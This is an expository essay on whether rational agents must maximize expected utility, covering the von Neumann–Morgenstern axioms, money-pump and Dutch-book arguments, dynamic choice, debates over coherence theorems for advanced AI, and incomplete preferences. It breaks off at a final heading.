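# Must rational agents maximize expected utility? Consistency, its costs and its limits

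## What it means for an agent's choices to be consistent

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers use it to describe agents. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. According to the theory, an agent that does not know how its choice will turn out should, for each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. It should then pick the option with the highest total.

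In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea a new foundation. They started from an agent's preferences instead of assuming that the agent assigns numerical values to outcomes. They set four conditions on how those preferences fit together and proved that any agent meeting them chooses as if it were maximizing the average of a numerical quantity, its utility. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether a rational agent has to meet all four. More recently, AI researchers have asked a separate question, whether very capable systems will meet them.

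### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

A preference is a comparison between two options. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. A lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and a prize can be another lottery.

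The four conditions, or axioms, apply to preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other. Someone who can neither rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty, nor call the two equally good, breaks this axiom.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. A job-seeker who prefers a fascinating, badly paid job to a middling one, and the middling one to a dull, very well paid one, but the dull job to the fascinating one because that pay gap is too big to ignore, breaks it.
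- Independence: the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when it weakly prefers a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, whatever it gets the rest of the time (for any p above zero). Someone who prefers $2,400 for certain to 33 chances in 34 of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, breaks it.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for an extra $10 breaks it.

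In the independence example, the agent could face the choice between the certain $2,400 and the 33-in-34 gamble only 34% of the time, and get nothing otherwise. It would then be choosing between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. The only change is an added chance of getting nothing that both options share, and an agent that satisfies independence ignores what the options have in common. The example simplifies a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, in which many people choose in a similar way and see nothing wrong with it.

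Whether the axioms are plausible depends partly on what a preference is. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), distinguish two readings. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since an agent facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent can choose without having reached any such judgment. Steele and Stefánsson also defend the continuity axiom against a common objection by pointing out that people who reject, in the abstract, a gamble that risks death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

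### The theorem and what it leaves out

Suppose the set of basic outcomes is finite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ p_L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ p_M(x)·u(x),

where p_L(x) is the probability of x under L. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery.

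An example with three holidays, which Steele and Stefánsson use, makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good as Bangkok. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Now suppose the agent is offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, it can swap Bangkok for the equivalent lottery without making the coin toss better or worse, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries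 by expected utility. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a best and a worst outcome and that all these comparisons form one ranking.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent the same preferences, since Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. Any function a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. So a utility has no meaning by itself, and adding one person's utilities to another's requires a further assumption about how the scales compare.

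The theorem concerns what an agent prefers, not how the agent arrives at its preferences. An agent can satisfy all four axioms by habit, by instinct or by following orders, without ever calculating an expected utility. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which of the two has the higher expected utility. If calculating takes time or effort, simply turning one way or the other generally has higher expected utility than calculating. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, Cardiff has the higher utility because the agent prefers it, so the higher utility cannot explain the preference.

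Another limitation is that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, like the odds on a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for agents that must rely on their own degrees of belief, deriving both a utility function and a probability function from a longer list of axioms. Most arguments about whether consistency is necessary concern the four axioms above or similar ones.

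### Three meanings of "necessary"

"Rational agents must maximize expected utility" can be a claim about what rationality requires. Gustafsson defends this claim in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), mainly by using money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. He finds compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something that is almost a money pump against agents that violate continuity. If he is right, an agent with cyclic preferences is irrational even if nobody ever offers it a trade, because the preferences themselves are at fault. Others deny that rationality requires completeness. As Steele and Stefánsson describe this view, rationality constrains the judgments an agent has made but does not oblige it to make more. Many who hold it require only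 that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other requirements.

The same sentence can instead be a warning that an inconsistent agent will defeat its own ends. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues this way about pizza toppings. Any consistent ranking of mushroom, pineapple and onion keeps an agent from paying for trades that bring it back to the topping it started with, but logic can't determine which topping tastes best. Such a warning holds only in certain circumstances, because an agent's losses depend on the offers it meets. The job-seeker with cyclic preferences loses nothing in a town with one vacancy.

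Finally, the sentence can be a prediction that capable agents will be consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the view that advanced AI will tend to pursue favored outcomes consistently, because of arguments like the one about pizza. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write that researchers who work on making AI act on human values have traditionally assumed something similar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption and also deny that rationality requires maximizing expected utility.

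The prediction does not follow from either of the other claims. A machine may lack a property that it ought to have. The risk of loss is not enough either, because an agent may lose more by repairing an inconsistency than by keeping it. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) allows for this even in a superintelligent agent. A prediction needs facts about how people build and train the machine and what it will encounter.

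### Choosing through a decision tree

The axioms are about preferences between pairs of lotteries, but agents make choices in sequence, and much of the case for the axioms depends on what happens over a sequence of choices. A decision tree is a diagram of such a sequence. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and chance determines the branch at each chance node.

An agent with the preferences that violated independence will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. If it draws any of tickets 35 to 100, it gets nothing and the game ends. If it draws one of the first 34, it reaches a choice node, where it can take $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 unless the ticket turns out to be number 1. Before the draw, the agent can also pay $5 to sign a contract that commits it to the gamble.

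At the start, gambling at the later node gives a 33% chance of $2,500, and taking the money gives a 34% chance of $2,400. The agent prefers the gamble, and we suppose it would do so even after paying the $5. But once it holds one of the lucky 34 tickets, it prefers the certain $2,400. Its tastes have not changed, but its preference about what to do at the later node depends on whether it has reached that node yet.

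There are three ways to handle such a tree.

| Way of choosing | Before the draw | With a ticket from 1 to 34 | Result, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Keeps the $5, expecting to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $5 for the contract | Has to gamble | 33% chance of $2,500, less $5 in every case |
| Resolute | Keeps the $5, planning to gamble | Gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500 |

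A myopic agent, which Steele and Stefánsson also call naïve, chooses without predicting its later choices. Here it ends up with the result it liked least at the start. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice node, treats that choice as settled, and then works back to the present. It sees that it would take the $2,400, so it pays for the contract. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out.

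With these numbers, the resolute agent does best according to the preferences all three agents held at the start. The sophisticated agent ends up $5 poorer than the resolute one whichever ticket it draws, so it has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in one respect and worse in none.

An expected-utility maximizer does not face this problem. If s is the utility of $2,400 and g is the expected utility of the gamble at the later node, then at the start the plan to gamble beats the plan to take the money by 0.34 × (g − s), because the other 66 tickets contribute the same amount to both plans. This difference is positive exactly when g is greater than s, which is also when the agent will want to gamble on reaching the node. This agreement between plan and later choice is called dynamic consistency, and the economist Peter Hammond used it to defend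 expected utility theory. He showed that only an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability can count on following whichever path looked best at the start, in any decision tree.

Hammond's argument works against sophisticated agents, so a defender of other preferences can reply that agents should be resolute. Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes the version that the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold, in which a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when this leads to an act that, taken alone, does not serve them best. A resolute agent therefore gives up decision-tree separability, the principle that what to choose at a node depends only on the options still open from there.

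Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this is coherent. If the agent at the later node really prefers the $2,400, it is hard to see what choosing the gamble would mean. And if it gambles because it cares about sticking to plans, then keeping the plan is part of the outcome and belongs in its description. Backward induction has a weakness too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that it assumes an agent would go on trusting its own future rationality even at nodes it could reach only by acting irrationally. The ticket tree is too short for this assumption to matter, but it can matter in longer trees.

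### When consistency rules nothing out

Counting the value of keeping a plan as part of the outcome is a move that can excuse any inconsistency. The agent that broke independence might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than winning nothing in an ordinary raffle, because of the regret. If these are two different outcomes, its choices no longer conflict with the axiom. The job-seeker might say that taking the dull job over the fascinating one is a different outcome from taking it over the middling one. Then the three choices involve six outcomes, each appearing once, so there is no cycle.

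A version of Shah's construction shows that any deterministic policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible course of events, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. It treats an outcome as a whole history, including every act of the agent. A history gets utility 1 if all the agent's acts are the ones the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 for certain, even if other events are random. No policy can do better, and one that might depart from it gets less than 1 on average. Shah scores each act separately, but the idea is the same. By this standard, a machine that only spins its left wheel maximizes expected utility, and so does a chess program that resigns on the first move. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behavior. Whatever an agent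 has done so far, some utility function ranks that history above all others.

The axioms restrict how different comparisons fit together, and comparisons can conflict only if they share outcomes. If every choice produces outcomes that appear in no other choice, an observer cannot show that the agent is inconsistent.

Requiring consistency rules out choices only if there is a limit on what counts as a difference between outcomes. The bluntest limit is to describe an outcome only by the final state of the world, such as which job the agent has and how much money, leaving out how it got there and what it turned down. The job-seeker is then inconsistent again, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next in a circle. But this limit is too strict for many agents. A person who cares about keeping promises, or about whether a prize was awarded by a fair draw, cares about how things came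 about, and that doesn't make her inconsistent.

Steele and Stefánsson describe two less blunt approaches. One is to admit a difference between outcomes only where an agent could reasonably care about it; John Broome, Philip Pettit and James Dreier are among the philosophers who have discussed limits of this kind. The other is to look for the description that best balances simplicity against fit with everything else the agent appears to want, so that nobody can invent a special concern to excuse a single odd choice. (Some theorists accept the emptiness instead and treat the theory as a way of organizing what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, with no pass or fail.)

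Either limit is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, which does not follow from the four axioms. This matters most for the claim that inconsistent agents defeat their own ends. To show that an agent did so by paying to go in a circle, we have to assume that it wanted to keep the money and did not value the trip.

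## The argument that inconsistent agents can be exploited

Suppose a professor wants to keep his money and places no value on swapping itself. He is choosing among three contracts at one university. Contract A makes him a full professor on $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professor on $5,500 and contract C an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a higher rank.

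The professor starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for $1, and he accepts. He then pays another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. Each time, he prefers the contract he gets to the one he gives up. He ends up with A again and $3 poorer, and the dean can start over. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a story like this in 1955, and *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a retelling in which each swap costs $20.

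The dean only needs the professor to prefer each contract by some margin, so that he will give up something small enough to get it. This can be money or anything else the professor would rather keep.

### Pumps for agents that look ahead

A professor who knows all three offers in advance can do better by backward induction. He can see that he would accept the last swap, from B to A. Accepting B in place of C would therefore leave him with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave him with C and $1 poorer. He prefers C, so he accepts the first swap and refuses the second. He has paid the dean $1 for a contract he likes better than his original one, so he has not been pumped.

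In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on agents with foresight. The dean still makes three offers, but whenever the professor refuses a swap, the dean offers it again. The professor will accept the last offer whatever it is, since every swap gives him something he prefers. If he refuses the first offer, he still has A. Accepting the second would then take him through C to B, and refusing it would take him to C, so he would accept. If he accepts the first offer, he has C. Accepting the second would then take him through B to A, and refusing it would take him to B, so he would again accept. His first decision is therefore between finishing with B, if he refuses, and finishing with A, if he accepts. He prefers A, even with the extra dollar in fees, so he pays for all three swaps knowing that he will end up with the A he started with.

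The weak point is the assumption that the agent trusts his own later rationality, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz questioned. Suppose the professor expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would respond irrationally to the other two and end up with C. Then he should refuse the first offer, because refusing leads to B. He expects to act irrationally only after an irrational choice, so he can still be rational everywhere else.

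Their own pump avoids this. The professor holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one. The table is easiest to follow from the bottom row up.

| Offer | If he takes it | If he refuses it | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 and hear no more offers | A, less $1 | Finishes with B | Takes it |
| Swap A for B, free | B | Finishes with C | Takes it |
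| Swap A for C, free | C | Keeps A | Takes it |

He pays $1 to keep a contract that he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. The argument needs no assumption about how he would behave after a mistake, because each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the game. Suppose he could reach the offer of C without making a mistake. He would then take C, and, foreseeing this, he ought to have taken B when he could. So he can reach the offer of C only by making a mistake. He can likewise reach the offer of B only by making a mistake, because he ought to have paid the dollar. Gustafsson also lengthens the sequence until the agent pays more than a million dollars for A, provided that adding a penny to every option would not change the agent's preferences.

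### What the argument rests on

Getting from this story to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational takes several premises. Gustafsson's version needs these:

- An agent that strictly prefers one thing to another would pay some small price for it.
- The agent knows every coming trade and uses backward induction, at least where it has made no irrational choice so far.
- Decision-tree separability holds, so that only the options still open bear on what it is rational to choose.
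- It is irrational to pay, knowingly, for what one could have kept for free.
- A sequence of offers like the dean's is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent into irrational conduct in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The victim's knowledge of the coming trades matters because exploiting someone who knows less than the swindler shows nothing about that person's preferences. The last premise rests on Gustafsson's idea that being rational is never a matter of luck, so whether the professor is rational should not depend on which dean he happens to meet.

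Decision-tree separability is easier to reject. The professor could adopt a rule never to make a choice that completes a circle, and then no dean could exploit him. Separability lets him remember everything and use it to predict what the dean will do, but he may not count an option he no longer has as a reason for or against one he still has. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on an online forum, calls the premise unrealistic on the grounds that it bans memory, which somewhat overstates the premise.

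Gustafsson defends the premise by asking what the rule would require when the professor, still holding A, can swap it for C. The professor prefers C, so if he keeps A, he acts against his own preference. If he comes to prefer A instead, he escapes the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to make him do. He might care about avoiding the pump for its own sake, but then he resembles someone who finishes a bad meal because he has paid for it. This is a good case against the rule as a standard of rationality. It does not show that no agent would follow the rule, and an agent that did would avoid losing the dollar.

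Another worry is that the argument would also count consistent agents as irrational. Suppose an agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to what it holds, but must give everything back and pay a fee if it accepts them all. An agent that likes money seems bound to accept every offer and so to lose, however consistent its preferences. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be bound to accept them all, since it would foresee the loss. But wherever it stops, one more offer would have brought another dollar. Every strategy in this game is dominated, including every strategy of an expected-utility maximizer. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation, and not every missed gain, as a sign of irrationality. Anyone who says that rational agents never follow dominated strategies has to make an exception for games like this one.

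### Bets against one's own beliefs

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already made a similar point about beliefs in 1926. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her figures were 40%, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents.

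These bets are a Dutch book. The bookmaker can't construct one against her if her two figures add up to 100%. More generally, an agent that bets at the prices its degrees of belief make fair is safe from Dutch books exactly when those degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A related argument, with bets placed before and after the agent receives new evidence, supports the standard rule for updating beliefs.

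The Dutch book argument doesn't limit what an agent may want. The professor could have flawless beliefs about the weather, the university and the dean and still pay for three swaps. The argument also assumes that the woman values every cent equally. A Dutch book can therefore show that an agent's probabilities are faulty, but expected-utility consistency is a condition on preferences, and arguing for that condition requires an example like the dean's swaps.

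### Are there any coherence theorems?

In the 2000s these arguments moved from people to machines. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems that improve themselves converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He gave the reason in a talk on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007): whatever design a system starts from, improving itself means removing its vulnerabilities, the places where it is open to loss or even death. One of his examples needs no dean. As Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats it, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wrote the Arbital page about pizza toppings, added that a whole family of "coherence theorems"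 points to the same conclusion. (Coherence is the usual word for consistency in this literature.)

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the results usually called coherence theorems and found none showing that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | What it starts from |
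|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when an expected-utility function represents them | The axioms, with probabilities given |
| Savage | The same kind of representation, with the agent's probabilities derived as well | A longer list of axioms, completeness among them |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Conditions on beliefs only |
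| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Complete and transitive preferences over how each act turns out |

Only the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, concerns dominated strategies. An example shows how much it establishes. A man checks his barometer each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella. The barometer reads low on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. He scores 1 for having the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. If he takes it only when the barometer is low, he averages 0.8 in both rain and dry weather. If he takes it only when the barometer is high, he averages 0.2 in both. The first policy dominates the second, which is not the best policy at any probability of rain. Always taking the umbrella averages 1 in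 rain and 0 in dry weather. No policy dominates this one, and it is best for anyone who thinks rain is likely enough.

The theorem derives probabilities from the avoidance of domination, but it assumes the scores of 1 and 0. A man who could not compare getting wet with carrying an umbrella for nothing would have no such scores, so the theorem would not apply to him. Omohundro's derivation has the same gap, because someone who has no view on which of two cities is better can avoid travelling in circles without having a ranking.

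Critics replied that Thornley had picked a peculiar definition. One commenter preferred a looser one from Yudkowsky, on which a coherence theorem is any result of the form "an agent that doesn't defeat itself in this way is consistent in that way." Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would surely count under that definition. Thornley answered that critics could define the term however they liked, but either no such theorem exists or it does not support the conclusion that people draw from it. The commenter thought this was an unfair objection to the term, because a term can name a rough category of theorems without every argument based on those theorems being sound.

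The name matters less than the substance, on which the two sides were closer than they sounded. It is easy to prove that an agent with cyclic preferences and a fixed price for every swap can be pumped for money. Both sides also agreed that an agent that has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley denies that this holds without the completeness condition. The argument then depends on whether an agent must have complete preferences. Gustafsson uses a separate money pump to argue that it must, and Thornley proposes a policy for escaping that pump.

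### A theorem without a trader

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a small result that involves no trades. For example, a robot is in a house with three rooms. Every minute it can stay put or go to any other room, with no chance involved. The game ends after an hour, and only the room it is in then has any value.

Suppose the robot always stays where it starts. For this to be the best policy, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall and the bedroom, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could move to either but doesn't. By the same reasoning, the hall and the bedroom must each be at least as valuable as the other rooms. The policy can therefore be the best one only if all three rooms have equal value, in which case every other policy is just as good.

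The general proof extends this idea. If an optimal agent sometimes chooses one of two available next states and sometimes the other, it must value them equally. It must then also value equally the final states it would go to from each. If X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z, so these equalities can link many final states. When they link all of them, the agent's policy is optimal only if it values every final state equally. When they don't, Wentworth and Lorell show how to assign the final states values that are not all equal and that make the policy optimal. With a little slack in the equations, the result also covers approximately optimal agents.

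Wentworth and Lorell let utility depend only on the final state, which rules out utility functions like Shah's that reward an agent for whatever it does. They argue that consistency matters for an agent that acts now to affect something much later, and that a system that looks inconsistent by this standard must mostly be pursuing short-range goals.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* acknowledges that its theorem leaves out uncertainty, and that the proof would fail if the agent did not know which state it was in. A reader raised a different problem, asking whether the theorem already assumes utilities that the agent is trying to maximize. This objection seems right about the robot. Nothing in its behavior shows that it lost anything. It may be indifferent among the rooms or unable to rank them, and then staying put is sensible. We can call its policy a failure only if we already know that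 it wanted to end up in a particular room.

### By whose preferences is it a loss?

The professor approved of every swap, so it is unclear by what standard he lost. *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade one apple for $2, spend the $2 on two apples, trade those for $4 and buy four apples. It can also trade in the other direction until it has almost nothing. Since it is indifferent at every step, it is indifferent between one apple and any number of them. Such an agent can just as well conclude that it would be better to become less consistent as more.

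People could plausibly form cyclic preferences, because they can't hold a whole situation in mind and different comparisons bring out different features of it. Suppose someone compares three prizes, two at a time: five lovely plates, the same five plates with ten ugly ones added, and five passable plates. He might prefer the larger set to the five lovely plates alone, because the ugly ones can serve as spares. But he might prefer the passable plates to the larger set, because their average quality is higher. And he would of course prefer the five lovely plates to the five passable ones. Nobody seems to have run exactly this experiment.

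If each swap cost him 25 cents, he would probably notice that he was losing money, according to this answer, because he would also compare what he has now with what he had three swaps ago. He has the same plates and 75 cents less. The professor can make the same comparison. He prefers having contract A to having contract A and $3 less, and his mixed feelings about rank and salary don't affect this preference because the two options differ only in money.

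That seems enough to make the $3 a loss by his own preferences. But it is not a proof, because three of his other preferences, taken in order, lead from A to A minus $3 by steps that are each an improvement. Gustafsson gives the direct comparison priority by assuming that one should not pay for what one could have kept. Most people will accept this premise, but an agent could reject it without contradicting itself any more than it already did.

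Even an agent that accepts the premise may have reason only to stop trading. The $3 loss doesn't determine whether the professor should care less about rank or less about salary, and he can keep his money by sending the dean away without changing his preferences. So the argument gives him more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent, but only where he can't avoid the loss by giving up less.

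### When no exploiter appears, and when many do

Unlike Gustafsson's claim about rationality, the warning that inconsistent agents will defeat their own ends depends on whether anyone like the dean is around. *Agency and Coherence*, another forum post, compares lifeless surroundings with a population of consistent agents. In lifeless surroundings, traps occur at random, and an inconsistent agent falls only into those it happens to meet. Consistent agents will go looking for it, because they can live on its inconsistency. On this account, the danger grows with the number of capable agents nearby.

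Economists have found that the loss from exploitation can also shrink. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life and would therefore pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs him nothing extra, because a competitive market sells apples to everyone at the same price. But if he believes that only apples from one particular farm will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him up to $10 million.

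Laibson gives the example of a consumer whose preferences change with the date. She has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. On day 1 her utility is ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days and ln is the natural logarithm. On day 2 it is ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. Each extra unit consumed on the same day adds less utility than the one before, and she always gives the current day twice the weight of each later day. On day 1 she wants to consume equal amounts on days 2 and 3, and she wrongly believes that she will still want this on day 2.

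| Her consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After a trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After a trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A lone arbitrageur, a trader who profits from differences in price, can offer her terms so poor that each trade leaves her utility at that moment unchanged, so she has no reason to refuse. On day 1 she gives up some of her consumption on days 1 and 2 for a smaller amount on day 3, and on day 2 she gives up more on day 3 than she gets back on day 2. She ends with less on all three days, and the arbitrageur keeps about a third of a unit. (Laibson calls this a Dutch book, as economists often do with money pumps.) The arbitrageur could not have exploited her if she had foreseen what she would do on day 2. He also cannot exploit her if he has competitors,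 because they offer her better terms until no profit is left, and she ends with what she had at the start.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved this in general. In a competitive market equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behavior. This is because she always swaps things of equal market value, and a bundle with less of everything would be worth less. The result holds for consumers whose utility is a sum over dates, as in the example. Their preferences may change from one day to the next but are consistent on any given day, so the theorem does not cover the professor.

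Whether agents can be exploited also depends on whether trading is free. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades have a cost, money pumps become possible again, but only against agents who are wrong about what they will do later. Costs matter in Omohundro's example because competition among taxi drivers can lower the fare to the cost of driving but not to zero, so the traveler keeps paying for as long as he keeps going round.

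An inconsistent agent can also lose without being exploited. Suppose the consumer starts instead with 2.5 units on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1.5 on day 3. In a competitive market she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1, even if she foresees everything she will do. No arbitrageur makes a profit, and nobody has pumped her, since she has more on day 1 than she started with. But the result is worse than her starting allocation by the preferences she has on each of the three days.

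## Agents that cannot rank every pair of options

The professor can rank any two contracts, and the dean exploits him because his rankings form a circle. An agent can also break the axioms by having no ranking for some pairs of options. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a stranger who has found her long-lost wedding album offers to swap it for the egg. She prefers neither to the other. She satisfies the completeness axiom if she is indifferent between them, but violates it if she can't compare them.

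### The sweetening test

Thornley tells indifference from a missing comparison by making one option slightly better, using the egg and the album as his example. The woman is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, so adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it, and removing a dollar from it makes her prefer the other. A dollar makes no such difference with the egg and the album. She doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg minus a dollar, though a million dollars might be enough to give her a preference. She has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which means that she prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them.

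Someone who has to choose between two options need not prefer either one, so the need to choose does not show that preferences are complete. The woman may toss a coin and keep the egg. If the egg came with a dollar, an indifferent person would take the egg and the dollar, but she might still toss the coin.

The test relies on transitivity. If a person is indifferent between the egg and the album and prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, transitivity requires them to prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Someone who ranks every pair but violates transitivity could therefore give the same answers as the woman. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out exactly which conditions on rational preference make such answers a sign of incompleteness. They conclude that the answers need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one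 only for an agent whose preferences are complete. Only an agent with a gap in her preferences, like the woman, can give these answers and still be transitive.

### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating the completeness axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom. He found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for how agents ought to be.

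Aumann showed that an agent with gaps can still have a utility function that respects all its preferences: whenever the agent prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility. But such a function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody can work out from the function alone where the gaps are. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions, U, instead of one. The agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

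Σ p_X(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ p_Y(x)·u(x) for every u in U.

If one utility function ranks the first lottery higher and another ranks the second higher, the agent cannot rank the two. The theorem keeps transitivity and independence but needs a different continuity axiom, because an agent that cannot rank every pair may not find any mixture of the best and worst options exactly as good as the middle one.

Suppose two functions represent the woman's preferences. One reflects what things would sell for and the other what they mean to her family.

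| Option | Sale value | Family value |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 2 |
| Egg and a dollar | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Album | 2 | 10 |
| Coin toss between egg and album | 6 | 6 |
| Grandmother's ring | 5 | 5 |

Both functions put the egg and a dollar above the egg, so she prefers it. They rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and an extra dollar doesn't change that. She also can't rank the ring against the egg or the album. But she prefers the coin toss to the ring, because both functions give the toss 6 and the ring 5. This is odd, since whichever prize she wins, she won't prefer it to the ring she gave up. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents a puzzle about choice under uncertainty for agents like her, who care about several things and can't rank every pair of options. He develops a new theory of choice in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires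 complete preferences.

An agent may also be unable to rank two options because it lacks information. A man who knows nothing about two horses may be unable to rank a $10 bet on one against a $10 bet on the other, even though he can easily rank sums of money. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) describe work that represents such agents by sets of expected utilities, in which both the probabilities and the utilities can differ.

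According to Steele and Stefánsson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill in the missing rankings consistently. As far as transitivity goes, this is possible exactly when no circle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The professor fails this test because his preferences already form a circle, but the woman passes because she could adopt either of her two functions, or their average, without giving up any preference she has. If rationality requires only extendibility, she has done nothing wrong.

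### A money pump that nobody has to enter

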